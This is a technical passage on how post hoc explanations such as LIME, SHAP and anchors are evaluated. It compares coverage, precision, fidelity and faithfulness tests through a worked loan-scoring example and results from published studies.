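*Interpretable Regional Descriptors* (Dandl, Casalicchio and colleagues, 2023) attributes part of this narrowness to the search itself. The anchor search either fixes a feature at the person's own value or leaves it free. Dandl and colleagues look for ranges instead. In their example, a 22-year-old asks for €4,000 to buy a car and is refused because the model rates the loan as a moderate risk. The rating would stay the same for any age from 19 to 22, any amount from €4,000 to €5,389 and any level of savings, even if several of these changed at once. Coverage is then the share of the data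 that falls inside all the ranges, and the aim is a precision of 100%. They compute both from a finite set of cases, so a precision of 100% means only that no exception turned up in that set.

### How far a LIME or SHAP explanation reaches

LIME and SHAP explanations don't specify which other inputs they apply to. In LIME, the weight of an altered copy of the input falls gradually with distance, so there is no distance at which the explanation stops applying. SHAP values divide up the score for a single prediction and don't describe any other. Ribeiro and colleagues call this problem unclear coverage. They trained a model to classify sentences as positive or negative. When they used LIME to explain its prediction for a sentence containing "not bad", the word "not" had a positive weight. A reader who then expects "not" to make the prediction more positive for a sentence containing "not good"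 will be wrong.

An explanation may apply to many cases beyond the one it explains without the reader knowing. All three LIME surrogates computed earlier for the refused applicant, from equal weights to a very narrow kernel, give the right decision for all four combinations of missed payment and debt at the lender's cut-off of 40. Someone who sees only the coefficients cannot tell this.

LIME doesn't specify the region an explanation covers, so measuring its coverage requires choosing one. In *Nothing Else Matters*, an earlier paper on anchors, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) assumed that a LIME explanation covers every case within a certain distance of the one it explains, and they tried a range of distances. They explained two 400-tree models, one predicting income and the other hospital readmission. At every level of coverage, anchors were more precise than LIME. Two well-chosen anchors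 covered 65% of the cases in the income data and 81% in the hospital data.

The comparison of LIME's and anchors' coverage in *Anchors* depended on how the researchers defined the region where a LIME explanation applies. They let a simulated user apply the explanation wherever the surrogate gave a probability above some threshold, because thresholds on distance had done strictly worse. They then tuned the threshold on the test data until LIME was as precise as the anchors. Across nine combinations of three datasets and three types of model, LIME covered more cases in five and anchors in four. On average, a single anchor covered between 1% and 29% of the test cases. Real users could not tune the threshold this way. A simulated user who applied each LIME explanation to every case was right between 66% and 81% of the time, compared with 93% or more for anchors. The simulations are good evidence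 that people can go wrong when an explanation has no stated region, but they don't show that anchors apply to more cases.

### What readers did with anchors and LIME

Ribeiro and colleagues also tested anchors on 26 students who had taken or were taking a machine learning course. The students saw some of a model's predictions, then one or two explanations, and then tried to predict what the model would do in new cases, with the option of answering "I don't know". Coverage here is the share of cases in which a student made a prediction, and precision is the share of those predictions that were correct. Two of the tasks used tables of data, on income and on rearrest after prison, and the other two used a model that answers questions about a picture.

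| Task and number of explanations | Precision, LIME | Precision, anchors | Coverage, LIME | Coverage, anchors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income, one | 68.3% | 100.0% | 89.2% | 43.1% |
| Rearrest, one | 98.1% | 97.8% | 55.4% | 24.6% |
| First picture, one | 57.5% | 93.0% | 71.5% | 31.9% |
| Second picture, one | 76.3% | 98.9% | 54.2% | 27.3% |
| Income, two | 89.9% | 87.4% | 78.5% | 62.3% |
| Rearrest, two | 72.9% | 95.8% | 63.1% | 45.4% |

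Students were much more precise with anchors than with LIME in four of the six rows and marginally less precise in the other two. They also answered faster with anchors in every row, taking 13 seconds per income prediction after one explanation, compared with 28.5 for LIME. The most worrying result for LIME is on the first picture. Without any explanation, students answered 40% of the questions, and 61.5% of those answers were right. After a LIME explanation, they were confident enough to answer 71.5% of the questions, but their precision fell slightly.

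Multiplying coverage by precision gives a rough estimate of the share of all cases the students got right. After one explanation of an income prediction, that share was about 61% with LIME and 43% with anchors. LIME users got more cases right in every row, but they were also wrong in about 28% of the income cases, while anchor users were wrong in none. Which method is preferable depends on how much harm a confident mistake would do. Someone deciding whether to pay off a debt before reapplying is probably better served by "I don't know" than by a confident answer that may be wrong.

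With 26 participants, small differences in the table mean little. The students also predicted only the model's decision, so the study doesn't show whether either kind of explanation helps people understand a score.

### Cases near a local surrogate

Another way to give a local surrogate a boundary is to assign it a radius. *Optimal Local Explainer Aggregation for Interpretable Prediction* (Li, Cummings and Mintz, 2020) does this for a collection of surrogates, each centred on one case in the data. A case is covered if it lies within the radius of at least one surrogate. A surrogate's fidelity is the share of cases within its radius that it labels the same way as the model. Li and colleagues search for the collection with the highest coverage, subject to a maximum number of surrogates and a minimum fidelity for each one. They use the minimum fidelity rather than the average because they have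 medical uses in mind, where a good average could hide a surrogate that fails a particular group of patients.

Coverage is meaningless without a minimum fidelity, since large enough radii would take any surrogates to 100%, but the minimum makes high coverage harder to reach. Li and colleagues explained a model that sorts people into four patterns of Parkinson's disease progression or a group without the disease. When they required 90% fidelity, their collection of surrogates covered only 40% to 50% of the data. Decision trees fitted to imitate the model everywhere covered all of the data, with about 70% fidelity. For every 100 people, the trees would match the model for about 70 and contradict it for 30. The collection would match it for about 40, contradict it for four or five, and leave more than half without an explanation. On the simpler task of predicting whether someone has the disease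 at all, the trees did at least as well as the collection and covered everyone.

Fidelity checks an explanation against the model, and it would rule out the short-history explainer. A surrogate that denies everyone with a short history agrees with the loan model only half the time if the three inputs are independent and each is equally likely to be true or false. But fidelity would miss a subtler error. Suppose, as in an earlier example, that the applicants with a short history are exactly those who have missed a payment. A surrogate that denies people with high debt and a short history then agrees with the model on every applicant in the data. It has 100% coverage and 100% fidelity, even though it uses an input that the model ignores. Exposing the error would require running the model on an applicant with a missed payment and a long history, and the data contain no such person.

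### Features in the chosen explanations

SP-LIME's feature coverage is the total importance of the features that appear in a chosen set of explanations. It depends only on the absolute values of LIME's weights and is calculated without running the model again. Coverage would therefore stay the same if the sign of every weight were reversed, or if the weights for a missed payment and a short credit history were swapped in every explanation. An explainer that gives weight only to a short credit history reaches maximum coverage with a single explanation of a refused application, because no other feature has any importance.

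Noise can also raise coverage. A feature counts as covered if its weight is not zero, so a stray weight of 0.01 counts as much as a weight of 40. If LIME lists every feature, one explanation will often cover them all. The measure is useful only when each explanation is limited to a few features. A high value then shows that the selected explanations are varied, which is useful to know when a person will read only ten out of 50,000.

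Ribeiro and colleagues adapted submodular pick to anchors by having it cover cases instead of features. This version looks for a small set of rules that together apply to as many validation cases as possible. For a model of rearrest, a single anchor covered 4.8% of the test cases on average, while ten anchors chosen this way covered about half. A report of "coverage from submodular pick" could refer to either version, but only the anchor version measures how many people the explanations apply to.

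### Intervals around an attribution

LIME and Kernel SHAP usually work from a sample of on/off combinations, so their values contain sampling error. *Reliable Post hoc Explanations* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2020) introduced BayesLIME and BayesSHAP to show how large this error might be. Both methods start from a weak assumption about the coefficients of the linear formula, update it with the model's outputs on the altered copies, and return, for each coefficient, a range that should contain it with 95% probability. The centre of each range is the ordinary LIME or Kernel SHAP value.

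Interval coverage is the share of these ranges that contain the value unlimited sampling would give. Slack and colleagues computed ranges from 100 altered copies and used the result from 10,000 copies as the true value. Unlike the other measures, this one has an ideal value of 95%, and coverage above that is not an improvement, because a wide enough range would always contain the true value. BayesLIME came close to the ideal, with coverage from 91.4% to 97.2% across two tabular datasets and two image datasets. BayesSHAP ranged from 87.9% to 98.4%. Its coverage was 89.6% on a set of 1,000 German loan applications, so its ranges missed the true value about twice as often as they should. Slack and colleagues describe both methods as well calibrated, which seems a little generous to BayesSHAP on tabular data.

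The intervals are useful for deciding when to stop sampling. By Slack and colleagues' formula, halving the width of an interval takes about four times as many samples. The number needed also varies between inputs. For pictures of the handwritten digit 4, reaching the higher levels of certainty took from 200 to 20,000 extra samples, so a fixed default will be too many for some inputs and too few for others.

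However, the target is always the answer that the same method would give with unlimited samples. For the refused applicant's missed payment, LIME converges on 35 or 40, depending on the kernel width. With enough samples, the ranges around 35 and 40 would no longer overlap, and each could still contain its own target 95% of the time. The short-history explainer gives 60 however many samples it takes, so any range around 60 always contains its target.

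Slack and colleagues also estimate how badly the linear formula fits the model, and this error does not shrink to zero as the sample grows. In the equal-weights version of the loan example, the formula misses each of the model's scores by 7.5 points, even when no uncertainty about its coefficients remains. A report that gives only the coefficients' ranges omits this error.

### The share of the score accounted for

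A lender might also say that its explanations account for 100% of the score. This share is

$$\frac{\sum_i \phi_i}{f(x) - \phi_0},$$

the sum of the attributions divided by the gap between the applicant's score and the starting value. For exact SHAP it is always 100%, because local accuracy requires the values to add up to the gap. (If the gap is zero, the share is undefined.) The refused applicant's values of 35, 25 and 0 add up to 60, and so do the short-history explainer's 0, 0 and 60. Kernel SHAP forces its values to add up even when it has sampled very few combinations, so a share of 100% is no evidence of adequate sampling either.

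LIME's coefficients do not have to add up to this gap. For the refused applicant, they add up to 60, 70 or nearly 90, depending on the kernel width, which would be 100%, 117% or nearly 150% of the gap. These percentages do not show which width is best.

The share becomes harder to interpret when a letter lists only the strongest features. For the lender with the extra term $100A(1-C)$, this applicant's marginal SHAP values were 46.25 for the missed payment, 16.25 for the debt and −25 for the short history. The gap is 37.5 points, so the two positive features add up to 167% of it. If we divide by the sum of the absolute values instead, their share is 71%. Both calculations are reasonable, and a reader can't tell from the percentage alone which one the lender used.

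The sum of the SHAP values is a good check for software mistakes. If a file contains values from last year's model, they will usually add up to last year's score, not the one the lender acted on. Values in log-odds will not add up to a probability. The check takes one addition per file and could catch errors that delivery coverage misses, but it cannot detect points assigned to the wrong feature.

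### Comparing the measures

| Measure | Share of what | What a high value shows | How a wrong explanation can match it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery coverage | Decisions | Most files contain an explanation | Put any numbers in the files |
| Valid-output coverage | Inputs | The method rarely fails in the specified way | Always return a non-zero list |
| Rule coverage | Cases from a chosen distribution | The rule applies widely | Drop the rule's conditions, which lowers precision |
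| Coverage within a radius | Cases in the data | Most cases are near some surrogate | Widen the radius or, if there is a minimum fidelity, name a correlated input |
| Feature coverage | Total importance of the features | The chosen explanations are varied | Swap the weights of two features |
| Interval coverage | Intervals (ideally 95%) | The stated sampling error is about right | Return the same wrong value every time |
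| Share of the score | Gap from the starting value | The values add up | Give all the points to one feature |

Only rule coverage and coverage within a radius are paired with a measure, precision or fidelity, that compares the explanation with the model's decisions. For a single explanation, coverage tends to fall as this second measure rises. Adding a condition to a rule can never make it apply to more cases, and people usually add one to make the rule more precise. In the loan example, adding "high debt" to "a missed payment" halves the coverage and doubles the precision.

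Coverage alone can be misleading, as recent results for classifiers of three-dimensional shapes show. Xing and Lagniez (2026), in *MiSS*, divide each shape into parts and look for the smallest set of parts that preserves the model's prediction when other material replaces the rest. On a standard collection of 12,311 shapes, with one of two classifiers, Anchors had 35% coverage and 59% precision, while their own method had 15% and 87%. Anchors had higher coverage, but the prediction changed about four times in ten when only its chosen parts were kept. Coverage here is the share of random combinations of one shape's parts that include every part in the explanation, not the share of shapes to which the explanation applies, so an explanation with more parts will normally have lower coverage.

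Coverage and precision tend to trade off, but there are exceptions. On a table of bank data, Xing and Lagniez's method scored slightly higher than Anchors on both coverage (51.0% against 50.5%) and precision (99.8% against 98.1%). Using several rules can also increase coverage without reducing precision, though it gives people more to read. For example, three rules describe every decision of the loan model: it denies applicants with both a missed payment and high debt, approves those without a missed payment, and approves those without high debt. Together, these rules have 100% coverage and 100% precision. A model with hundreds of inputs would need far more rules, and many of them would apply to very few people.

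For the lender's letters, the choice of denominator may matter more than the trade-off. The rule "a missed payment and high debt" covers every applicant the model refuses, and these are the applicants to whom the lender owes reasons. If the two marks are independent and each occurs in half of all applicants, the same rule covers only 25% of applicants, which looks poor beside a delivery rate of 98%.

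## Testing whether an explanation is faithful to the model

Most coverage figures stay the same if a SHAP or LIME explanation lists the wrong features. That error is hard to detect because testers would need to know which features the model used, which is what the explanation was meant to tell them. Some researchers therefore test explanations on models for which they already know the features used. Others alter the input and check whether the model's output changes as the explanation implies.

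### Models with known reasons

Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME on models small enough to inspect directly. They trained logistic regressions and decision trees to classify book and DVD reviews as positive or negative, and restricted both so that no prediction used more than ten words. For each test review, they computed LIME's recall, which is the share of the words the model used that LIME also listed. Average recall was above 90% for both kinds of model on both sets of reviews. Another method, which removes words one by one, did much worse on the trees because changing a single word often has no effect on a tree's output.

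This was an easy case, partly because LIME's lists also had ten places, enough for every word the model could have used. If a tree used four words, a list with those four and six irrelevant ones would still have a recall of 100%. Logistic regression also suits LIME well, since it is itself a linear formula passed through a curve. Recall would expose the short-history explainer, which scores zero, but it doesn't measure whether the numbers in an explanation are right. For the loan model, a list that gave the missed payment 1, the debt −500 and the short history 90 would have perfect recall, because it contains both of the features the model uses. The result is good evidence that LIME can find the right features in a simple model, but weak evidence about models with hundreds of interacting inputs.

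For text, some testers compare explanations with passages people have marked as evidence for the right answer. Sarpong and Commey report that explanation methods that score well on tests of the model's behaviour often miss the words people marked. Agreement with human annotators is closer to a measure of plausibility than of faithfulness, so these misses don't count against the methods.

### Planted cues

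A tester can also give a large model a known reason for its predictions by planting a cue in its training data. Ribeiro and colleagues trained an image classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 more photographs, it predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom. The researchers showed ten of its predictions, including two mistakes, to 27 graduate students who had studied machine learning. Before seeing LIME's explanations, ten students trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow as something it might be using. Afterward, three trusted it and 25 mentioned snow.

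The students never saw explanations of a classifier that ignored the cue, so the experiment can't show how often LIME would lead people to suspect a cue wrongly. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) measured such false alarms in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. Using X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs, they planted a hospital tag, stripes or a blurred background in the training images of one class. They counted a model as relying on a cue if adding the cue to other images moved more than 85% of them into that class, and as normal if no cue moved as many as 10%.

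The ideal explanation for a model that relies on the tag highlights only the tag. Adebayo and colleagues compared explanations from four gradient-based methods with this ideal, using a measure of visual similarity that is close to 0 for unrelated images and 1 for identical ones.

| Method | Hands, model uses the tag | Hands, model ignores it | Dogs, model uses the tag | Dogs, model ignores it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
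| Plain gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided Backprop | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

The methods highlighted the tag whether or not the model used it. On the dog photographs, someone who saw only the explanations could hardly have told the two models apart, and the plain gradient highlighted the tag slightly more for the model that ignored it. None of the methods reliably showed when a model relied on the blur.

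Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model themselves, how likely they were to recommend a dog classifier for use, on a scale from 1 to 5. For a classifier that relied on a planted cue, the median answer was 4 with no explanation and 3 with SmoothGrad, whether or not participants had been warned about such cues. The only group that clearly rejected the classifier, with a median of 2, had been warned and used TCAV, which tests a model's sensitivity to a concept the user names in advance. Someone who already suspects that a model relies on a hospital tag can use an explanation to check, but these results suggest that explanations are unlikely to reveal a cue nobody has thought of.

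SHAP and LIME were not among the methods in that study. *Feature salience* (Clark, Oliveira and colleagues, 2026), a more recent study, includes Gradient SHAP, a version of SHAP for neural networks. It used three sets of photographs, with a translucent watermark on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats in the first, on half of the dogs and half of the cats in the second, and on none in the third. The watermark helped distinguish dogs from cats only in the first set, and classifiers trained on that set learned to treat it as a sign of a dog. Their AUROC, the chance that a classifier scores a random dog above a random cat, fell from 0.92 to 0.79 when the watermark stopped being informative.

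Clark and colleagues then explained the same test images with and without the watermark. When the watermark was present, its area got about twice the average importance, whichever set the classifier was trained on. The watermark's presence explained 63% of the variation in the importance Gradient SHAP gave the area. Among classifiers trained on the first two sets, whether the watermark had been informative in training explained only 2%. They repeated the experiment with the colour scale reversed, so that high numbers meant dark pixels. The pictures looked the same and the classifiers were just as accurate, but Gradient SHAP now gave the area less importance with the watermark than without it.

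Clark and colleagues conclude that attributions mostly reflect how conspicuous something is in the image. That seems right if the goal is to find out what a model learned in training, but it doesn't mean Gradient SHAP was wrong about the classifiers. Classifiers trained without watermarks became slightly less accurate when one appeared, so they probably did respond to it. An attribution can correctly reflect that response without showing whether the model uses the watermark as evidence of a dog. Clark and colleagues answered that question without attributions, by changing how often the watermark appeared and measuring accuracy.

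Results are better when the question is coarser. *Which Modality Decides?* (2026) covers classifiers that take both a picture and a text, with a shortcut planted in one or the other. It tests whether the balance between picture and text in an explanation reveals predictions driven by the shortcut. InterSHAP, a method based on Shapley values, separated these predictions from normal ones with an AUROC of 0.985 on one dataset and 1.000 on the other. The testers had explanations of normal predictions for comparison and kept only cases in which the model had verifiably followed the shortcut. They also started with at most 15 inputs per group, so the perfect score is only a rough estimate.

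A model can also rely on a cue to some degree. *Hide and Seek* (2026) planted a coloured block in 0% to 100% of each class's training images, in steps of 10%, and trained a separate classifier at each of the 11 rates. It used a gap in accuracy to measure how much each classifier relied on the block, and correlated that gap with the attributions. This test is more demanding than comparing two extremes, because a faithful method has to track the amount of reliance.

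### Removing features and keeping them

Planted cues require training a special model, and a lender wants to test explanations of the model it already has. The usual approach is to alter the applicant's data and run the model again. Let $R$ be the set of features that an explanation names, $x_{\setminus R}$ the input with those features removed, and $x_R$ the input with only those features kept. Two common measures are

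$$\text{comprehensiveness} = f(x) - f(x_{\setminus R}), \qquad \text{sufficiency} = f(x) - f(x_R).$$

Comprehensiveness is the drop in the model's score when the features an explanation marks as important are removed. If the explanation is faithful, the drop should be large. Sufficiency is the drop when only those features are kept, and it should be small because they should nearly reproduce the score on their own. For the refused applicant, who scores 70, removing a feature can mean setting it to 0, the value it would have in a clean record.

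| Features named | Score without them | Comprehensiveness | Score with only them | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payment and debt | 10 | 60 | 70 | 0 |
| Missed payment | 20 | 50 | 30 | 40 |
| High debt | 30 | 40 | 20 | 50 |
| Short history | 70 | 0 | 10 | 60 |

The short-history explainer comes last on both measures, so either test would catch it.

A deletion curve extends comprehensiveness to a full ranking. The tester removes the features one after another, starting with the highest-ranked, and averages the drops in the score. If the order is missed payment, debt, short history, the drops are 0 (before any removal), 50, 60 and 60, with an average of 42.5. If the short history comes first and the missed payment second, the average is 27.5. An insertion curve starts with everything removed and restores the features in the same order. With a good ranking, the score quickly returns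 to its original value. Both curves depend only on the order of the features, so SHAP's values of 35 and 25 and LIME's narrow-kernel values of 50 and 40 get identical results, even though an applicant would predict different effects of clearing the debt from them.

Infidelity does test the numbers. For an attribution $\phi$ and a random change $I$ to the input, it is

$$\text{infidelity} = \mathbb{E}_I\Bigl[\bigl(\phi^\top I - [f(x) - f(x - I)]\bigr)^2\Bigr],$$

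the average squared difference between the drop that the attribution predicts and the drop that occurs. Lower is better. The tester has to decide which changes to make, and the loan model shows how much depends on that choice.

| Explanation (payment, debt, history) | Infidelity, removing one feature at a time | Infidelity, removing all three together |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP: 35, 25, 0 | 150 | 0 |
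| LIME, very narrow kernel: 50, 40, 0 | 0 | 900 |
| Short-history explainer: 0, 0, 60 | 2,567 | 0 |

LIME's list gives the exact effect of removing any single feature, because a very narrow kernel fits exactly those removals. When all the features are removed, SHAP's list is exact because its values must add up to the whole gap between the prediction and the baseline, but the short-history explainer's list is exact there too. A report of "low infidelity" is therefore nearly meaningless unless it also describes the changes made to the input.

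### The same list with opposite results

Suppose another lender uses the score 10 + 60·max(A, B), so either mark alone, the missed payment or the debt, raises the score to 70 and the second adds nothing. An explanation attributes the refused applicant's score to the missed payment only. Keeping just that mark leaves the score at 70, so the explanation has the best possible sufficiency, 0. Removing it also leaves the score at 70, because the debt is still there, so the explanation has the worst possible comprehensiveness, also 0. An explanation that named only the short history, which neither lender's model uses, would have the same comprehensiveness.

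The results reverse for a lender whose score is 10 + 60AB, which adds the 60 points only when an applicant has both marks. Removing the missed payment now lowers the score to 10, the largest possible drop, but keeping only that mark also gives 10. The same explanation therefore has the best comprehensiveness and the worst sufficiency. Exact SHAP values don't show this difference between the lenders, because they are 30, 30 and 0 for both when the reference is a clean record.

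Naming both marks would give the best result on both tests at either lender. The two tests conflict when the explanation has to be shorter than the model's full set of reasons. In practice, one ranking can do well on both. Zhou and Shah (2022), in *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics*, explained a language model that classifies sentences from film reviews. They averaged comprehensiveness and sufficiency over all list lengths, and compared existing methods with a search for the ranking with the best difference between the two averages.

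| Method | Comprehensiveness (high is better) | Sufficiency (low is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.218 | 0.212 |
| Removing one word at a time | 0.509 | 0.040 |
| SHAP | 0.612 | 0.034 |
| LIME | 0.682 | 0.033 |
| Direct search | 0.740 | 0.020 |

SHAP and LIME do far better than chance here, but the search beats both on both measures. Zhou and Shah ask why anyone who accepts these measures would use a method that wasn't designed to maximise them. One possible reason is that a ranking might score well only because of the quirks of a single test, but they found little sign of this, and the search also did well on other tests. However, the search returns only an order of importance, and an applicant may need to know by how many points the score would fall.

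Zhou and Shah also prove that some tests give one method the best possible score by definition. One popular test measures the correlation between the attributions and the drops in the model's output when each feature is removed separately. A method that defines importance as that drop always gets a perfect correlation. If SHAP scores lower, that may be because it measures something else.

*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) constructs a case in which three tests each give the best score to a different list of attribution values. The model has four features and gives the input a score of 20. Removing each feature separately lowers that score by 12, 3, 2 and 1. Infidelity uses the attribution values and removes one feature at a time, while the other two tests use only the two features with the highest attribution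 values.

| Values given to the four features | Infidelity (low is better) | Sufficiency (low is better) | Comprehensiveness (high is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

The top list gives the exact effect of removing each feature alone, yet it does worst on both of the other tests. Removing the last two features together lowers the score by 19, although removing them separately lowers it by only 2 and 1. The tests involve no randomness or sampling error, so more computation would not make them agree.

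*Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations* (Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz, 2022) uses "sufficiency" in another sense, for the share of other cases fitting an explanation that get the same prediction. For anchors, this is the same as precision. SHAP and LIME explanations don't state which cases they cover, so the paper assesses them on consistency instead, which is whether cases with the same explanation get the same prediction. Unlike LIME, SHAP is perfectly consistent, but only because its values and the starting value add up to the score. The short-history explainer is also perfectly consistent, because its single number reveals the score.

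Two other tests examine decisions instead of scores. In *A unified framework for evaluating robustness of Machine Learning Interpretability*, Chowdhury, Mustafa and colleagues (2025) studied classifiers that predict whether a site contains oil or gas. They call a feature necessary to the extent that changing it alone changes the decision, and sufficient to the extent that giving its value to cases with the opposite decision reverses those decisions. In some cases, LIME or SHAP ranked one feature above another even though it did not rank higher on necessity or sufficiency. The lender with max(A, B) shows how this can happen. The missed payment is fully sufficient for a refusal, but it is not at all necessary if the applicant also has high debt.

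### Inputs that never occur

All of these tests run the model on altered inputs, many of which are unlike anything in the training data. If half the words in a review are deleted, a classifier may respond to the garbled text as much as to the loss of those particular words. The lender with the extra term $100A(1-C)$, which is zero for every real applicant, is an extreme case. Removing the short history from the refused applicant's data raises the score from 70 to 170. In the test, the short history therefore appears to have a very large effect, but no real applicant could experience it.

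One remedy is to fill the gap with something realistic. For text, Zhou and Shah mention replacing a deleted word with a neutral marker or letting a language model suggest a substitute, though they simply delete words because that is common practice. For the loan, a tester could take the replacement from real applicants who match on everything else, much as conditional SHAP does. This solves the problem with the extra term but creates another. Missed payments and short histories always occur together in the lender's data, so the replacement for a missed payment is always another missed payment. The score stays at 70, so the missed payment appears to have no effect even in the original model, where it matters most.

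Another remedy is a procedure called ROAR (remove and retrain). The tester removes the top-ranked features from every case in the data, trains a new model on what is left, and measures how much accuracy is lost. Inputs with these gaps are familiar to the new model because it was trained on them. But a model trained without the missed payment can use the short history instead and lose no accuracy. The missed payment would then seem unimportant because the data allow equally accurate predictions without it, even though the lender's model relies on it. A tester could also train the model from the start on inputs with random gaps, which makes the test fair if the lender then uses that model.

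Realistic replacements and retraining both fail here because a correlated feature stands in for the missing one. Treating the missed payment and the short history as one feature helps, as it did for SHAP values. If half of all applicants have missed a payment, replacing the pair with values that are realistic for an applicant with high debt lowers the average score from 70 to 45. But a tester who needs to know which of the two the model uses has to accept some unrealistic inputs.

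### Recent tests of SHAP and LIME

An explanation method that does well on one dataset may not do well on another. *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (Pereira, Vitorino and colleagues, 2026) applied five measures of faithfulness, robustness and complexity to LIME, Kernel SHAP and a method that removes features one at a time, using 32 datasets. It compared cases that every model classified correctly with cases that every model got wrong. Explanation quality did not always follow prediction accuracy and seemed to depend mainly on the dataset's complexity and the distribution of its features. A lender therefore can't assume that an accurate model's explanations are faithful, and should run the tests on its own data.

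Spieker, Betten and Gotlieb (2026) tested SHAP and LIME in *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set*. Metamorphic testing is a software engineering method for checking whether outputs relate to each other as they should when the correct output is unknown. For example, shifting a feature with a large attribution should change the prediction more than shifting a feature with a small attribution by the same amount. Spieker and colleagues trained 85 models on each of two datasets, Californian house prices and wine quality ratings, and kept those whose error was within 15% of the best. That left 16 models for houses and 27 for wine.

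| Measure | Houses, SHAP | Houses, LIME | Wine, SHAP | Wine, LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation between attributions and effects of shifts | 0.626 | 0.711 | 0.290 | 0.313 |
| Top feature moves the prediction no more than the bottom one | 6% | 6% | 26% | 20% |
| "Irrelevant" features that matter when shifted | 33% | 30% | 28% | 26% |
| Sizes of the top two attributions out of proportion to their effects | 51% | 33% | 70% | 69% |

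SHAP and LIME both score above random attributions, which have a rank correlation of about zero, so both methods carry information about what the models respond to. The results are much weaker on the wine data, and Spieker and colleagues say this is probably because its 11 chemical measurements are correlated. The sizes of the attributions are less reliable than their order. On wine, a feature whose attribution is twice as large as another's usually does not have twice the effect.

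Two other checks compared pairs of models. When two models had the same top feature, shifting it usually moved both predictions in the same direction. The exceptions were 1% to 2% of the pairs for houses and 14% for wine. When SHAP gave two models different top features, the models' responses to shifts did not confirm the difference in 76% of the pairs for houses and 66% for wine.

Exact SHAP values can also fail these tests, so the figures are not simply error rates. In the linear model $10x_1 + x_2$, where both features average 0, a case with $x_1 = 0.05$ and $x_2 = 2$ has marginal SHAP values of 0.5 and 2, so the second feature ranks higher. But shifting $x_1$ by 1 moves the output by 10, while shifting $x_2$ by 1 moves it by only 1, which reverses the ranking. The rankings differ because SHAP measures how far a feature's present value moves the prediction from the average, while the test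 measures what a further change would do. Spieker and colleagues likewise say that a violation calls for a closer look but doesn't prove that the explainer is at fault. The figures are most useful as a warning to people who read attributions as forecasts of how the output will respond when a feature changes.

In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) studied the internal activity of GPT-2 Small, an old language model with 124 million parameters. They used a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite this activity as a list of 32,768 features, few of them active at once. They then trained a small classifier, known as a probe, to predict from these features whether a sentence from a film review was positive or negative, and used SHAP to explain the probe.

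They then edited 100 sentences in each of two ways, so they knew what caused any change in sentiment. In one set they deleted the word that carried the sentiment, and in the other they added a clause with a clear sentiment to a neutral sentence. They checked whether SHAP values could separate the internal features whose activity had changed from others chosen at random. The AUROC was 0.792 for insertions but 0.520 for deletions, barely better than guessing. The deletions had still affected the language model's output. The likelihood of "wonderful" relative to "awful" as the next word shifted in the expected direction in 77% of the deletion pairs, compared with 70% of the insertion pairs.

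Xie and Al-Moubayed suggest that a deletion spreads its effect over many features, changing each too little to detect. The reference data probably also contribute, because most of the features are inactive in most sentences. A feature that a deletion switches off therefore ends up close to its usual value, where SHAP assigns it little credit. Either way, a low SHAP value is poor evidence that a missing word made no difference.

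They also changed 116 internal features one at a time and measured the effect on the language model's choice between the two words. When the probe was a small neural network, the size of a feature's SHAP value had a correlation of only 0.28 with the size of its effect, and SHAP did not reliably indicate the effect's direction. SHAP and two gradient-based methods correlated much more strongly with one another, from 0.42 to 0.80. Part of the gap between SHAP and the measured effects may arise because SHAP explained the probe, while the effects were measured in the language model. If the probe relies on a feature that the language model barely uses, SHAP can explain the probe correctly and still not match the measured effects. The experiment is therefore a fair test of using the probe to understand the language model, but it can understate how well SHAP explains the probe.

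### What the explanation claims

Shanklin and colleagues offer a way to make sense of all this disagreement. They rewrite eight existing tests in terms of three choices. A tester chooses comparisons, meaning the altered inputs on which to run the model. The tester also chooses an assessment, which determines what counts in the explanation's favour at each comparison, and an aggregation, which combines the results into one number. For comprehensiveness, there is a single comparison, the input without the named features, and a larger drop counts in the explanation's favour. Sufficiency compares the input with a version that keeps only those features, and a smaller drop is better. A deletion curve has the same assessment as comprehensiveness but averages over several comparisons. (ROAR falls outside the scheme because it changes the model as well as the input.)

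Shanklin and colleagues argue that the idea of faithfulness alone can't settle these choices. An explanation is faithful if it is accurate about the model, but a bare list of features can be read as more than one claim. "Missed payment" could mean that the score would fall without the missed payment, or that the missed payment alone is enough to produce the score. At the lender with max(A, B), the first claim is false, as comprehensiveness correctly shows, and the second is true, as sufficiency correctly shows. A tester therefore has to state the claim before choosing the test, and should justify that choice by the purpose of the explanation, as Shanklin and colleagues do for US credit denials.

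If SHAP values are used to divide the gap between two scores among the features, the tester should check that they follow the Shapley formula for the stated reference data. If they are used to predict what happens when one feature changes, the tester should change one feature at a time, and SHAP will often fail this test. Testers shouldn't report a good result on one test as support for the other use.

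Other researchers treat the disagreement as a problem with the tests and try to rank them by reliability. Shanklin and colleagues cite work by Chan and colleagues, who compared tests by how often they scored faithful explanations above random ones. They also cite Tomsett and colleagues, who used reliability checks from psychological testing and found that tests of image explanations did not all measure the same thing. This approach is reasonable because some tests replace pixels or words at random, and a result that changes with every run is useless. A test is also useless if it can't distinguish a sensible explanation from a random one.

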